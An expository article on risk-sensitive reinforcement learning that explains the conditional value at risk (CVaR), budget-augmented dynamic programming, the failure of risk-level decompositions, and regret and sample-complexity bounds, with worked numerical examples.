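# Learning to maximise CVaR at a fixed risk tolerance: what regret and sample-complexity bounds show

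## What does it mean to learn with a fixed risk tolerance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trying them and observing a numerical reward. The agent usually seeks the behaviour with the highest average total reward. A high average can still include rare disasters, so researchers also study criteria that give bad outcomes more weight. One such criterion, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. The risk tolerance τ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before learning begins. An agent with τ = 0.05 tries to maximise the average total reward over its worst 5% of attempts.

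CVaR comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999) gave the formula that the learning algorithms still use. Bounds on how much experience a learning agent needs came much later. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) credit the first such bounds to Bastani and colleagues in 2022 and prove sharper ones for problems whose states fit in a table. Later in 2023, Zhao, Zhan and colleagues' *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* addressed problems with far too many states to list.

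### Episodes, policies and returns

The agent learns over a series of episodes. Each episode is one complete attempt at the task and lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its choices can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode.

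A policy's return varies between episodes because the environment is random and the policy may be too. Each policy therefore has a distribution of returns. The mean and the CVaR each summarise that distribution as one number, so that an agent can rank policies.

The agent has to learn the transition probabilities, which describe where each action leads from each state. Wang and colleagues assume that it already knows the rewards for each action in each state. In the tabular setting there are S states and A actions, few enough for the agent to keep a separate count for every state-action pair. For example, a delivery robot in a building with 200 junctions and four exits from each has 800 pairs, and it tallies where it ended up after each one. If the state is a camera image, no such table is possible, since the robot will hardly ever see the same image twice. It then needs function approximation,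 a model that applies what it learned in one state to similar states. Zhao and colleagues study the low-rank MDP, in which the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s is an inner product ⟨ψ(s′), φ(s, a)⟩ of two lists of d numbers. The agent knows neither the map ψ nor the map φ in advance. The dimension d replaces S in the bounds for this setting.

### CVaR and the quantile

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), start with how to estimate CVaR from data, which is to sort n sampled outcomes from worst to best and average the first nτ. They contrast this with value at risk, the older measure in banking, which is the quantile at the edge of the bad region. Because value at risk is the smallest loss among the worst cases, it does not change however bad the cases beyond the edge become. Rockafellar and Uryasev give an example from a portfolio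 of Japanese shares and options. With one choice of hedge, the portfolio gains at least a given amount 95% of the time, so its value at risk looks excellent, but in the remaining 5% it loses, on average, almost six times that amount.

Suppose an agent has two actions and each episode lasts one step. The safe action always returns 0.9. The risky action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01, so its average return is higher, at 0.99. But at τ = 0.05, the safe action has the higher CVaR. In 1,000 episodes with the risky action, about 10 return 0. The worst 50 episodes are those 10 and 40 that return 1, so they average 0.8. The worst 50 episodes with the safe action average 0.9.

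Sorting works for data in hand. For planning and for proofs there is a formula that avoids it. For a random return X,

CVaR(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺] / τ },

where (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of b, or zero if it does not. Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote it for losses, as a minimum; changing the signs gives the version for returns. Their confidence level β corresponds to 1 − τ, so the levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 that they describe as common are risk tolerances of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01.

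The best b is the τ-quantile of the return, q. If b rises by a tiny amount δ, the first term grows by δ. The shortfall also grows by δ, but only in the outcomes where the return is at or below b, so the second term grows by δ · P(X ≤ b)/τ. Raising b therefore increases the formula's value while P(X ≤ b) is less than τ and decreases it once that probability exceeds τ. If exactly a fraction τ of the returns lies at or below q, the expected shortfall below q is τ times the gap between q and the average of those returns. Dividing this shortfall by τ and subtracting the result from q leaves that average, which is the CVaR.

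For the risky action with τ = 0.05 and b between 0 and 1, the return falls short of b only when it is 0, and the shortfall is then b. The expression is therefore b − 0.01b/0.05 = 0.8b. It rises to 0.8 at b = 1 and then falls steeply, because every episode has a shortfall once b exceeds 1.

Many texts define CVaR as the average return given that the return is at or below the τ-quantile, which gives the wrong answer in this example. The τ-quantile of the risky action is 1 and no return exceeds 1, so this definition gives the overall mean, 0.99, instead of the correct 0.8. The definition is correct when the return has a continuous distribution. When single values carry positive probability, one must count only enough of the probability at the quantile to bring the total to τ, and Acerbi and Tasche include this correction in their definition. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and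 Tasche, 2002) compared several definitions in circulation and identified one that keeps its good properties for every distribution. The maximum over b needs no such correction, which is a practical reason to use it.

The best b need not be unique. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, gives the example of a return that is 0 with probability exactly τ and 1 otherwise. The expression in braces is then b − b = 0 for every b between 0 and 1, so every such b is a maximiser. An agent can therefore know the CVaR exactly without knowing which b is "the" quantile, which matters for proofs that try to identify the quantile.

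The risky action shows what τ does. For τ of at least 0.01 its CVaR is 1 − 0.01/τ.

| Risk tolerance τ | CVaR of risky action | CVaR of safe action | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | risky |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | risky |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | tie |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 | safe |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.90 | safe |
| 0.01 or less | 0 | 0.90 | safe |

At τ = 1, the "worst fraction" includes every outcome, so CVaR is the ordinary mean. As τ shrinks to 0, CVaR tends to the worst return the policy can produce, ignoring outcomes of probability zero. For the risky action, CVaR reaches that worst return as soon as τ falls to the probability of failure, because the worst fraction then consists entirely of failures.

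"Fixed" means that τ is an input to the learning algorithm, set before learning begins and not adjusted as the agent collects data. The bounds also assume that τ stays constant as the number of episodes grows. Chen points out that if τ shrinks as the episodes accumulate, terms that one could otherwise neglect may never become negligible.

With a fixed τ, the CVaR criterion applies once, to the return of the whole episode, so the agent's caution may reasonably vary depending on whether the episode started well or badly. The algorithms track this with a running budget. Applying CVaR again at every step, known as iterated CVaR, is a different problem with different best policies.

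### Regret and sample complexity

To say how well an agent learns, one needs a yardstick. Write CVaR* for the highest CVaR that any policy achieves in the problem, and π₁, π₂, … for the policies that the agent plays in successive episodes. Its regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ (CVaR* − CVaR(π_k)), summed over k = 1, …, K.

Regret depends on the policies the agent chooses, not on the returns it happens to get. Suppose the agent with τ = 0.05 takes the risky action for 100 episodes. Each episode adds 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 to its regret, for a total of 10. There is a 37% chance that all 100 episodes return 1, and the regret would still be 10, though the agent could not tell this from its own record. Regret also differs from the CVaR of the K returns the agent collected, which would mix the results of many different policies.

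If the agent keeps playing the same suboptimal policy, regret grows in proportion to K. A typical theorem bounds a learning agent's regret by C√K, where C depends on the size of the problem and on τ. The average gap per episode is then at most C/√K, which shrinks to zero, though halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. Such theorems usually hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks a small failure probability δ. Õ(·) denotes an upper bound that omits constants and logarithmic factors, and Ω(·) denotes a lower bound that omits constants. A minimax lower bound is a level of regret that no algorithm can beat on every problem in a class.

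Sample complexity is a number of episodes that suffices to find, with high probability, a policy whose CVaR is within ε of CVaR*. It ignores performance during those episodes, so an algorithm can have excellent sample complexity and still fail constantly while it searches. Regret counts every poor policy used along the way. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe finding a policy with high CVaR as easier than keeping regret low.

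A regret bound yields a sample-complexity bound with one line of algebra. If the regret is at most C√K, the average gap is at most C/√K, and this is no more than ε once

K ≥ C²/ε².

With C = 10, an average gap of 0.1 takes 10,000 episodes and a gap of 0.01 takes a million. The sample size also grows with the square of C, so a regret bound proportional to 1/τ gives a sample size proportional to 1/τ², while one proportional to 1/√τ gives a sample size proportional to 1/τ. At τ = 0.05 those sample-size factors are 400 and 20, so a 4.5-fold difference between the regret bounds becomes a 20-fold difference in the number of episodes.

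Converting a sample-complexity bound into a regret bound gives a weaker rate. An agent that has only a method for finding an ε-good policy in C²/ε² episodes can run that method first and then use the resulting policy in every later episode. Its regret is at most 1 per episode during the search and at most ε per episode afterwards. Choosing ε to balance these two losses gives a total regret over K episodes that grows like K^(2/3), which is worse than √K.

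In the bound for Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, K counts rounds of H episodes each, rather than single episodes. The gaps of the candidate policies over K rounds add up to at most Õ(H³Ad²√K/τ), so the average gap falls to ε after about H⁶A²d⁴/(τ²ε²) rounds. Multiplying by H episodes per round gives the H⁷ in their sample complexity. The agent leaves its candidate policy partway through these episodes to try random actions, so the sum measures how good the candidates are, not how well the agent did in the episodes it ran. This is regret in a looser sense than the definition above, but it is enough for the conversion.

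### Why the agent must keep one policy

The algebra shows that the K policies are good on average, but not which one to return. The usual answer is to pick one uniformly at random, and for CVaR it matters a great deal how one interprets that instruction.

Suppose one policy always returns 0 and another always returns 1. Their CVaRs are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If a fair coin toss at the start of each episode decides which policy to play, the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At τ = 0.5, the worst half of episodes all return 0, so the mixture has a CVaR of 0. Its mean return, however, is 0.5, the average of the two policies' means, which is why the question hardly comes up in ordinary reinforcement learning.

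For any fixed b, the value of b − E[(b − X)⁺]/τ for a mixture of two return distributions is the weighted average of its values for the two distributions. CVaR is the maximum of this expression over b. A single b must serve the whole mixture, while each policy on its own can use the b that suits it best, so the CVaR of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the CVaRs. Tossing a coin to choose between two policies therefore never gives a higher CVaR than the better of the two. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, state the same property for costs, where the maximum becomes a minimum and the inequality is reversed. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) gives the intuition by contrasting holding a blend of two random losses, which spreads the risk, with throwing a die to decide between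 two models, which adds variability.

More data does not fix this. In the earlier example, the safe and the risky action both have a CVaR of 0.9 at τ = 0.1, so both are optimal. An agent that alternates between them always has zero regret. But if it chooses by tossing a fair coin before each episode, its return is 0 with probability 0.005, 0.9 with probability 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The worst tenth of this distribution has probability 0.005 on a return of 0 and 0.095 on a return of 0.9, which gives a CVaR of 0.855. This is 0.045 below the optimum, however many episodes the agent runs.

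So the agent must draw one past policy and keep it for every episode. Wang and colleagues write that a low-regret method gives a good policy "by taking the uniform mixture of policies", but this is generally wrong if the agent draws a new policy in each episode. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm draws one round at random and returns that round's policy together with its starting budget b. The two must stay together because the policy's choices depend on the starting budget.

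The regret bound limits the drawn policy's gap only on average over the draw, so the draw can still pick one of the poor early policies. Since no gap is negative, Markov's inequality implies that if the average gap is at most ε, the drawn policy is within 3ε of the optimum with probability at least two thirds. To raise that probability, one can draw several candidates, run each for some extra episodes to estimate its CVaR, and keep the one with the highest estimate.

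### Putting returns on one scale

Papers scale returns differently. Wang and colleagues scale the return of the whole episode to lie between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues let each reward lie between 0 and 1, so returns and budgets range from 0 to H, although their formal definition of CVaR is written for a variable between 0 and 1. The same ε therefore means different things in the two papers. If H = 100, an error of 1 is one per cent of the range in Zhao and colleagues' paper, but it is the whole range in Wang and colleagues' paper and so guarantees nothing there.

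Multiplying every return by a positive number h also multiplies the CVaR by h. Acerbi and Tasche call this property positive homogeneity and list it among their axioms for any risk measure. Dividing a regret bound for returns between 0 and H by H therefore converts it to a bound for returns between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues do this to the bound of Bastani and colleagues before comparing it with their own.

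Rescaling returns from the range 0 to H to the range 0 to 1 divides the sample-complexity bound by H², because the bound is proportional to 1/ε². An error of ε on the 0-to-1 scale is an error of Hε on the 0-to-H scale, so replacing ε with Hε in the bound of Zhao and colleagues changes H⁷A²d⁴/(τ²ε²) to H⁵A²d⁴/(τ²ε²). Comparing the published H⁷ bound directly with a tabular bound for returns between 0 and 1 would overstate the difference by a factor of H², which is 10,000 for an episode of 100 steps.

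Even after every reward is divided by H, the two conventions cover slightly different problems. The division limits each step's reward to at most 1/H. Wang and colleagues limit only the total reward, so a single step can determine the entire return, as when an agent earns nothing until the last step and then gets either 1 or 0. The bound for rewards between 0 and 1 still applies to such a problem, but only in its original form, without the reduction from dividing by H.

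## Why does ordinary dynamic programming fail for CVaR, and what repairs it?

An agent that maximises its mean return can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every possible future and so cannot change which action is best. It can therefore plan backwards. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, records the expected reward, and uses those values to choose actions one step earlier. This method is called dynamic programming, and Bellman equations link each state's value to the values of the states that follow it. With CVaR, past rewards can change the best action, so a recursion over states alone can miss the best policy.

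### A case where the past matters

In a two-step episode with risk tolerance τ = 0.75, the first reward is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, and the agent reaches the same state either way. It then chooses between a sure reward of 0.1 and a gamble that gives 0.4 or 0 with equal probability. Its choice can depend on the first reward, so it has four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Returns and their probabilities | Mean | CVaR at τ = 0.75 |
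|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble only after 0 | 0 (¼), 0.4 (¼), 0.6 (½) | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Always gamble | 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 (¼ each) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Always take the sure reward | 0.1 (½), 0.6 (½) | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Gamble only after 0.5 | 0.1 (½), 0.5 (¼), 0.9 (¼) | 0.40 | 0.23 |

In the first row, the worst three quarters of episodes consist of all those that return 0 or 0.4 and half of those that return 0.6. Their average return is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 1/3.

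After a first reward of 0, both outcomes of the gamble fall within the worst three quarters of returns. CVaR includes them in full, so the gamble is better because its mean is higher. After a first reward of 0.5, winning the gamble raises the return to 0.9, which falls in the best quarter and is excluded from CVaR. Losing leaves the return at 0.5, which is included. By gambling, the agent would give up a sure 0.1 for a gain that doesn't count towards CVaR.

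A policy that depends only on the current state must act the same way in both cases, so it can achieve at most 0.30. Choosing between the two actions at random doesn't help, because a mixture of two policies never outperforms the better one.

Applying CVaR at τ = 0.75 to the second step alone doesn't help either. The gamble then has a CVaR of 0.4/3, or about 0.13, which beats the sure 0.1, so the agent always gambles and its total return again has a CVaR of 0.30. An agent that started with the best plan and solved the problem afresh at the second step would abandon the plan whenever the first reward was 0.5. Researchers call this time inconsistency. Maximising the mean avoids it because the mean of the whole return equals the average of its conditional means after the first step, a property that CVaR at a constant τ lacks.

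### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The standard repair comes from Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (average value at risk is another name for CVaR). They worked with discounted costs and showed that the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with a larger state. Wang and colleagues prove the version for returns over H steps, which starts from the formula for CVaR as a maximum over b. Writing R for the return and π for the policy,

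CVaR* = max over π of max over b of { b − E[(b − R)⁺]/τ }

= max over b of { b − (min over π of E[(b − R)⁺])/τ }.

We can swap the two maxima, so the inner problem is to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for a fixed b. At any point in an episode, the past affects the final shortfall only through how much of b is still to be earned. The augmented MDP therefore adds this remaining budget to the state, which becomes the pair (s, b). The agent starts with b₁ = b and subtracts each reward as it arrives.

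Let V_h(s, b) be the smallest expected shortfall that the agent can achieve from step h onwards, in state s with budget b remaining. After the last step, whatever remains of the budget is the shortfall, so

V_{H+1}(s, b) = b⁺.

For earlier steps, the agent averages over the reward r and next state s′ that follow each action and takes the action with the lowest result:

U_h(s, b, a) = E[V_{h+1}(s′, b − r)],

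V_h(s, b) = min over a of U_h(s, b, a).

Working back from h = H to h = 1 gives V₁(s₁, b) for every b, where s₁ is the starting state. The agent then chooses the b that maximises b − V₁(s₁, b)/τ and runs the policy from that budget.

In the worked case, suppose a budget of b₂ remains at the second step. The sure reward leaves a shortfall of (b₂ − 0.1)⁺, and the gamble leaves an expected shortfall of ½b₂⁺ + ½(b₂ − 0.4)⁺. The sure reward is better when b₂ is between 0 and 0.2, and the gamble is better when b₂ is above 0.2. When b₂ is 0 or less, the agent has already met its target, and both actions are equally good. Averaging the smaller shortfall over the two possible first rewards gives V₁.

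| Initial b | Budget and action after reward 0 | Budget and action after reward 0.5 | V₁ | b − V₁/0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4, gamble | −0.1, either | 0.100 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, gamble | 0, either | 0.150 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6, gamble | 0.1, sure | 0.200 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, gamble | 0.3, gamble | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 1.0, gamble | 0.5, gamble | 0.550 | 0.27 |

With the best starting budget, 0.6, the recursion finds the policy that gambles only after a 0. That policy's value is 1/3, as before.

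For any single policy, b − E[(b − R)⁺]/τ is a concave function of b, with one peak or one flat top, so a simple search finds the maximum. In the last column the policy changes with b, and the value rises to 0.33 at b = 0.6, falls to 0.30 at 0.7, stays flat until 0.9 and then falls again. A search that started on the flat stretch, where the agent always gambles, could stop with the wrong policy because the slope there is zero. The agent therefore has to check the whole range of b.

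### Why the budget is enough memory

A Markov policy in the augmented MDP chooses its action from the step number, the state and the remaining budget. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that, for CVaR and a wider family of risk measures, no policy with access to the full history can do better than the best Markov policy.

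For a fixed b, the expected shortfall is the expected value of a cost that is paid at the end of the episode and depends only on the final budget. Minimising it is therefore an ordinary MDP problem on the augmented state. By standard theory, such a problem has a deterministic Markov policy that is optimal among all policies, including history-dependent ones. Suppose this optimal policy starts from the best starting budget, b*. Its CVaR is a maximum over all b, so it is at least the value of the expression at b*, which is CVaR*. No policy can exceed CVaR*, so the policy's CVaR equals CVaR*. The same paper includes a test problem in which every policy that depends only on the original state falls short of the optimum, while the algorithms that track the budget learn to reach it.

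The shortfall arrives all at once, at the end of the episode. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, spread it over the steps. They track the cost x accumulated so far and write the risk measure as the minimum, over a parameter θ, of the mean of some function f_θ of the total cost. At a step with cost c, the augmented MDP charges

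f_θ(x + c) − f_θ(x).

Adding these charges over an episode cancels the intermediate terms and leaves f_θ(total cost) − f_θ(0). The second term is constant, so minimising the expected sum of the charges is the same as minimising the mean of f_θ(total cost).

For returns and a fixed starting budget, a reward r that arrives when the remaining budget is b reduces the shortfall by the smaller of r and b⁺. The agent can therefore treat this capped amount as its reward and maximise the ordinary sum, which over the whole episode is the smaller of the return and the starting budget. In the worked case with a starting budget of 0.6, the gamble after a first reward of 0 is worth 0.2 on average, more than the sure reward of 0.1. After a first reward of 0.5, only 0.1 of the budget remains, so winning the gamble is worth 0.1 instead of 0.4. The gamble is then worth 0.05 on average, less than the sure reward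 of 0.1.

The construction leaves the optimal policy and the extra state variable unchanged. It gives the agent feedback at every step and works for any risk measure of this form, which lets Chávez and Li derive sample bounds for several such measures at once.

### What the extra coordinate costs

The augmented MDP has far more states than the original. If the budget can take 100 values, 200 junctions become 20,000 augmented states. The agent needs hardly any more data, though, because it computes each change in the budget by subtracting the reward. It has to learn only where each action leads from each original state, and that does not depend on the budget. It can therefore use one recorded move from junction 12 to junction 13 to update its estimates for every budget it might have had at junction 12.

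Wang and colleagues therefore note that their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, does not need to explore different budgets. The simpler of the two exploration bonuses they analyse does not depend on the budget b. An algorithm that treated every pair of state and budget as a separate, unknown state would have a much worse regret bound. With a grid of √K budgets, replacing S by S√K in a bound of order √(SAK) gives growth of order K^(3/4) instead of √K.

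The extra computation is harder to avoid, because the recursion needs V_h(s, b) for every budget b between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues (2023) round each reward up to the next multiple of a small number η, following an idea of Bastani and colleagues. If the budget starts on this grid, subtracting rounded rewards keeps it there, so the agent needs only about 1/η budgets per state.

Rounding rewards up makes the rounded problem at least as good as the real one, which suits an algorithm that explores optimistically. To prove this, Wang and colleagues need to handle policies that react to exact rewards, which an agent in the rounded problem cannot see. They let the agent sample a simulated exact reward from the distribution of those that round to the value it saw, and feed that to the policy. The simulated history has the same distribution as a real one, and each rounded reward is at least as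 large as the simulated reward it replaces. The best CVaR in the rounded problem is therefore at least the true CVaR*.

When the agent runs its policy in the real problem, each reward can be up to η smaller than its rounded value, so the return can be up to Hη smaller. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting loss of CVaR by Hη/τ per episode. The factor 1/τ is unnecessary here, because if no return falls by more than Hη, the average over the worst fraction τ of returns can't either.

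They choose η = 1/√K. Summed over K episodes, their per-episode bound on the added regret comes to H√K/τ. This grows with K as fast as the regret bound it is added to, although they describe it as lower-order. A finer grid with η = 1/(H√K) removes the factor H from this term but multiplies the running time by H².

The running time is of order S²AHK/η². In each of K episodes, for every combination of H steps, S states, 1/η budgets and A actions, the algorithm averages over S next states and up to 1/η reward values. With η = 1/√K, the running time is of order S²AHK². For the delivery robot, with 200 junctions, four exits from each, 50 steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, that is about 8 × 10¹⁴ elementary operations. The same kind of recursion for the mean, without a budget, needs about 8 × 10¹⁰.

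### CVaR as a worst case over models

Expense of this kind led researchers to look for a different extra coordinate, and they found one in a second formula for CVaR:

CVaR(X) = min over ξ of E[ξX], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/τ and E[ξ] = 1.

Suppose an adversary can multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ of at most 1/τ. The adversary lowers the mean the most by applying the full factor to the worst fraction τ of outcomes and zero to the rest, and the resulting mean is the CVaR. With τ = 0.05, the adversary can raise a 1% chance of failure to 20%, which gives the risky action in the earlier example a CVaR of 0.8.

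*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended this to MDPs. It showed that the CVaR equals the mean return under the worst changes an adversary can make to the transition probabilities. The adversary can multiply the probabilities at every step, but the product of the factors along any path must be at most 1/τ. At τ = 0.05 the product can reach 20, so the adversary might multiply one probability by 20, or one by 4 and a later one by 5, but cannot use the full 20 at every step. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore also protects its mean return against limited errors in its model. This protection covers only events with nonzero probability in the model, since the adversary cannot raise a probability of zero by multiplying it.

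Chow and colleagues write the factors as depending only on the current and next state, but when different histories lead to the same state, the equivalence needs an adversary who can take past rewards into account. In the worked case, the worst adversary for the policy that always gambles raises the chance of a first reward of 0 from 1/2 to 2/3. It then leaves the gamble's odds unchanged after a 0 and makes the gamble certain to fail after a 0.5. This gives a mean of 0.30, which is the CVaR. An adversary who had to treat the gamble the same way in both cases could lower the mean only to about 0.37.

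### Tracking the risk level, and where it goes wrong

The adversary's view suggests keeping track of the risk level y instead of the budget. It starts at τ. When the agent moves to state s′, the adversary's factor ξ(s′) changes the level from y to yξ(s′). For a fixed policy, Pflug and Pichler had proved that

CVaR_y(R | s) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) CVaR_{yξ(s′)}(R | s′),

where the sum runs over next states, each factor is at most 1/y, and the factors average to 1. To turn this into a planning method, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose the best action separately for every pair (s, y).

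The method gives the right answer in the worked case. The level starts at 0.75, rises to 1 after a first reward of 0 and falls to 0.5 after a first reward of 0.5. At level 1 the agent maximises the mean, so it gambles. At level 0.5 the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the agent takes the sure 0.1.

It was also more attractive than the budget because the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, however large the rewards, and a single computation was supposed to give the best policy for every risk tolerance. Chow and colleagues claimed to have proved that the method was optimal, and several later papers built on it.

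Eight years later, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the claim was false. Its counterexample has one decision and uses τ = 0.5. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, a safe action gives 0, and a risky action gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

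If the agent plays safe, the worst half of episodes all return 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it takes the risk, it loses 50 in 20% of episodes and the rest of the worst half return 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best CVaR is therefore 0, but the risk-level method computes 4, and a finer grid of risk levels doesn't change this.

The true problem is a maximum over policies of a minimum over the adversary's factors, so the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds. The method mistakenly reverses this order and lets the agent respond to the adversary. To hold the safe policy down to 0, the adversary must put all the weight on state 1. The risk level there is then 1, at which the risky action is worth its mean of 40, and the agent would switch to it. To prevent the switch, the adversary moves some weight to state 2. Its best compromise is a weight of 0.6 on state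 1, which gives a value of 4. No real policy can achieve this value, because a real agent in state 1 has no adversary's weights to observe. The budget formulation avoids the problem because it exchanges two maxima instead of a maximum and a minimum. Hau and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not affect such methods.

The decomposition remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level, and Hau and colleagues suspect this is why the error went unnoticed. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found that evaluation can also fail for policies that do depend on the risk level. The method may assign a state a different level from the one implied by the adversary's worst response to the whole policy, and the policy may take different actions at the two levels. The computed value is never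 lower than the true CVaR, and it is higher when no assignment of levels fits both the worst response and the actions taken. Any error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is.

Godbout and Durand also showed that one risk-level policy cannot always serve every tolerance. In a version of the counterexample with three actions in state 1, the best plans for τ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach that state with a risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. They advise training a separate policy for each risk tolerance, and say budget methods require this too. But when the transition probabilities are known, a single budget recursion covers every tolerance, because τ does not appear in V_h(s, b) and affects only the final choice of b. In the worked case, the same V₁ gives b = 0.1 at τ = 0.25, b = 0.6 at τ = 0.75 and b = 0.9 at τ = 1. The agent takes the sure reward after a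 0 at τ = 0.25, and always gambles at τ = 1.

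## Why does a smaller risk tolerance need more data?

Tracking the budget adds little to what the agent must learn, but a small τ can add a lot, because CVaR depends only on the worst outcomes and the agent sees few of them. This effect is easiest to work out in a multi-armed bandit, which has no states. In each episode, the agent chooses one of A actions, called arms, and the reward from that arm is the return. The agent initially knows nothing about the arms' reward distributions and learns about an arm only by pulling it.

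### Two arms that differ only in how often they fail

Suppose every arm returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first arm succeeds with probability 1 − τ, so the worst fraction τ of its outcomes are all failures and its CVaR is 0. The second arm succeeds with probability 1 − τ + x, where x is less than τ. The worst fraction τ of its outcomes includes failures with total probability τ − x and successes with total probability x, so its CVaR is x/τ. A CVaR gap of Δ therefore requires a difference in failure rates of only x = τΔ.

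The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence one pull gives, on average, that an arm is the first kind and not the second. It is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's probabilities under the two hypotheses:

KL = τ log(τ/(τ − x)) + (1 − τ) log((1 − τ)/(1 − τ + x)).

For small x, the first term is about x + x²/(2τ) and the second is about −x + x²/(2(1 − τ)). The two x's cancel, which leaves x²/(2τ(1 − τ)), or roughly x²/τ if one ignores constants. Evidence adds up over pulls, and telling the arms apart takes a total of about 1. The agent therefore needs about τ/x² pulls. Substituting x = τΔ gives

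number of pulls ≈ 1/(τΔ²).

For a CVaR gap of 0.1, this works out as follows.

| Risk tolerance τ | Failure rates of the two arms | Pulls of each arm | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% and 45% | 200 | 100 and 90 |
| 0.1 | 10% and 9% | 1,000 | 100 and 90 |
| 0.01 | 1% and 0.9% | 10,000 | 100 and 90 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% and 0.09% | 100,000 | 100 and 90 |

Whatever the risk tolerance τ, the agent needs to see about 100 failures, because it is trying to detect a difference of about 10, and a count of 100 rare events typically varies by that much. With τ = 0.01, it takes 10,000 pulls to collect 100 outcomes from the worst 1%, whereas an agent that maximises the mean can detect a gap of 0.1 with about 100 pulls.

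### A lower bound for any number of arms

Wang and colleagues turn this comparison into a minimax lower bound. For any algorithm and any τ below 1/2, there is a bandit problem with rewards of 0 and 1 in which the expected regret over K episodes is at least

(1/(24e)) √((A − 1)K/τ).

In their proof, arm 1 succeeds with probability 1 − τ + x and all the others with probability 1 − τ. Each pull of an arm other than arm 1 adds x/τ to the regret. Since the other A − 1 arms share at most K pulls, the algorithm pulls at least one of them no more than K/(A − 1) times on average. If that arm instead succeeds with probability 1 − τ + 2x, it is the best arm, and each pull of arm 1 adds x/τ to the regret.

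An algorithm that does well in both problems has to pull arm 1 most of the time in the first and rarely in the second. It can tell them apart only by pulling the neglected arm, and each pull gives evidence of at most 8x²/τ. If x² = (A − 1)τ/(8K), the expected total evidence over all K episodes is at most 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then implies that the probabilities of getting each problem wrong add up to at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18. An algorithm that gets a problem wrong chooses a suboptimal arm in at least K/2 episodes, and each of these adds x/τ to the regret. Substituting the value of x gives the bound.

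The theorem as published requires only K ≥ √((A − 1)/(8τ)), which is too weak. With 10,001 arms and τ = 0.0001, it allows K = 3,600. The lower bound on regret is then about 9,200, but regret can't exceed 1 per episode, or 3,600 in total. The proof works once K is at least (A − 1)/τ. That is about 1/τ pulls per arm, enough to expect about one outcome from the worst fraction τ of each arm's outcomes. For smaller K, the same two problems with x fixed at about a third of τ show that regret can grow in proportion to K, so no algorithm can guarantee much progress before it has had the chance to see each arm's bad outcomes.

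### From arms to states

The extension to MDPs uses a tree. The agent starts at the root, and each of its A actions leads to a different branch, so there are A states at the second step, A² at the third and A^(H−1) at the last. It receives no reward until the last step, when it gets 0 or 1 with a probability that depends on the final state and action. Each of the A^H possible sequences of actions is then equivalent to one arm of a large bandit. The tree has

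S = 1 + A + … + A^(H−1) states, and A^H − 1 = (A − 1)S.

Replacing A − 1 with (A − 1)S in the bandit bound gives a lower bound of order √(SAK/τ). With four actions and four steps, the tree has 85 states and 256 action sequences. The leading term of upper bounds for tabular MDPs has the same order, and Chen has shown this without assuming continuous returns.

In this construction, the number of states depends on the horizon. With four actions and 50 steps, the tree would have more than 10²⁹ states, so the result as stated does not cover the delivery robot with its 200 junctions. The construction can easily be extended so that the outcome is settled after four steps and the agent then waits until step 50 for the reward. Waiting changes neither the returns nor what the agent can learn, so a problem with few states and a long episode can be just as hard. The construction does not show that a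 long horizon itself makes learning harder, because its returns lie between 0 and 1 however long the episode is, and H does not appear in the bound.

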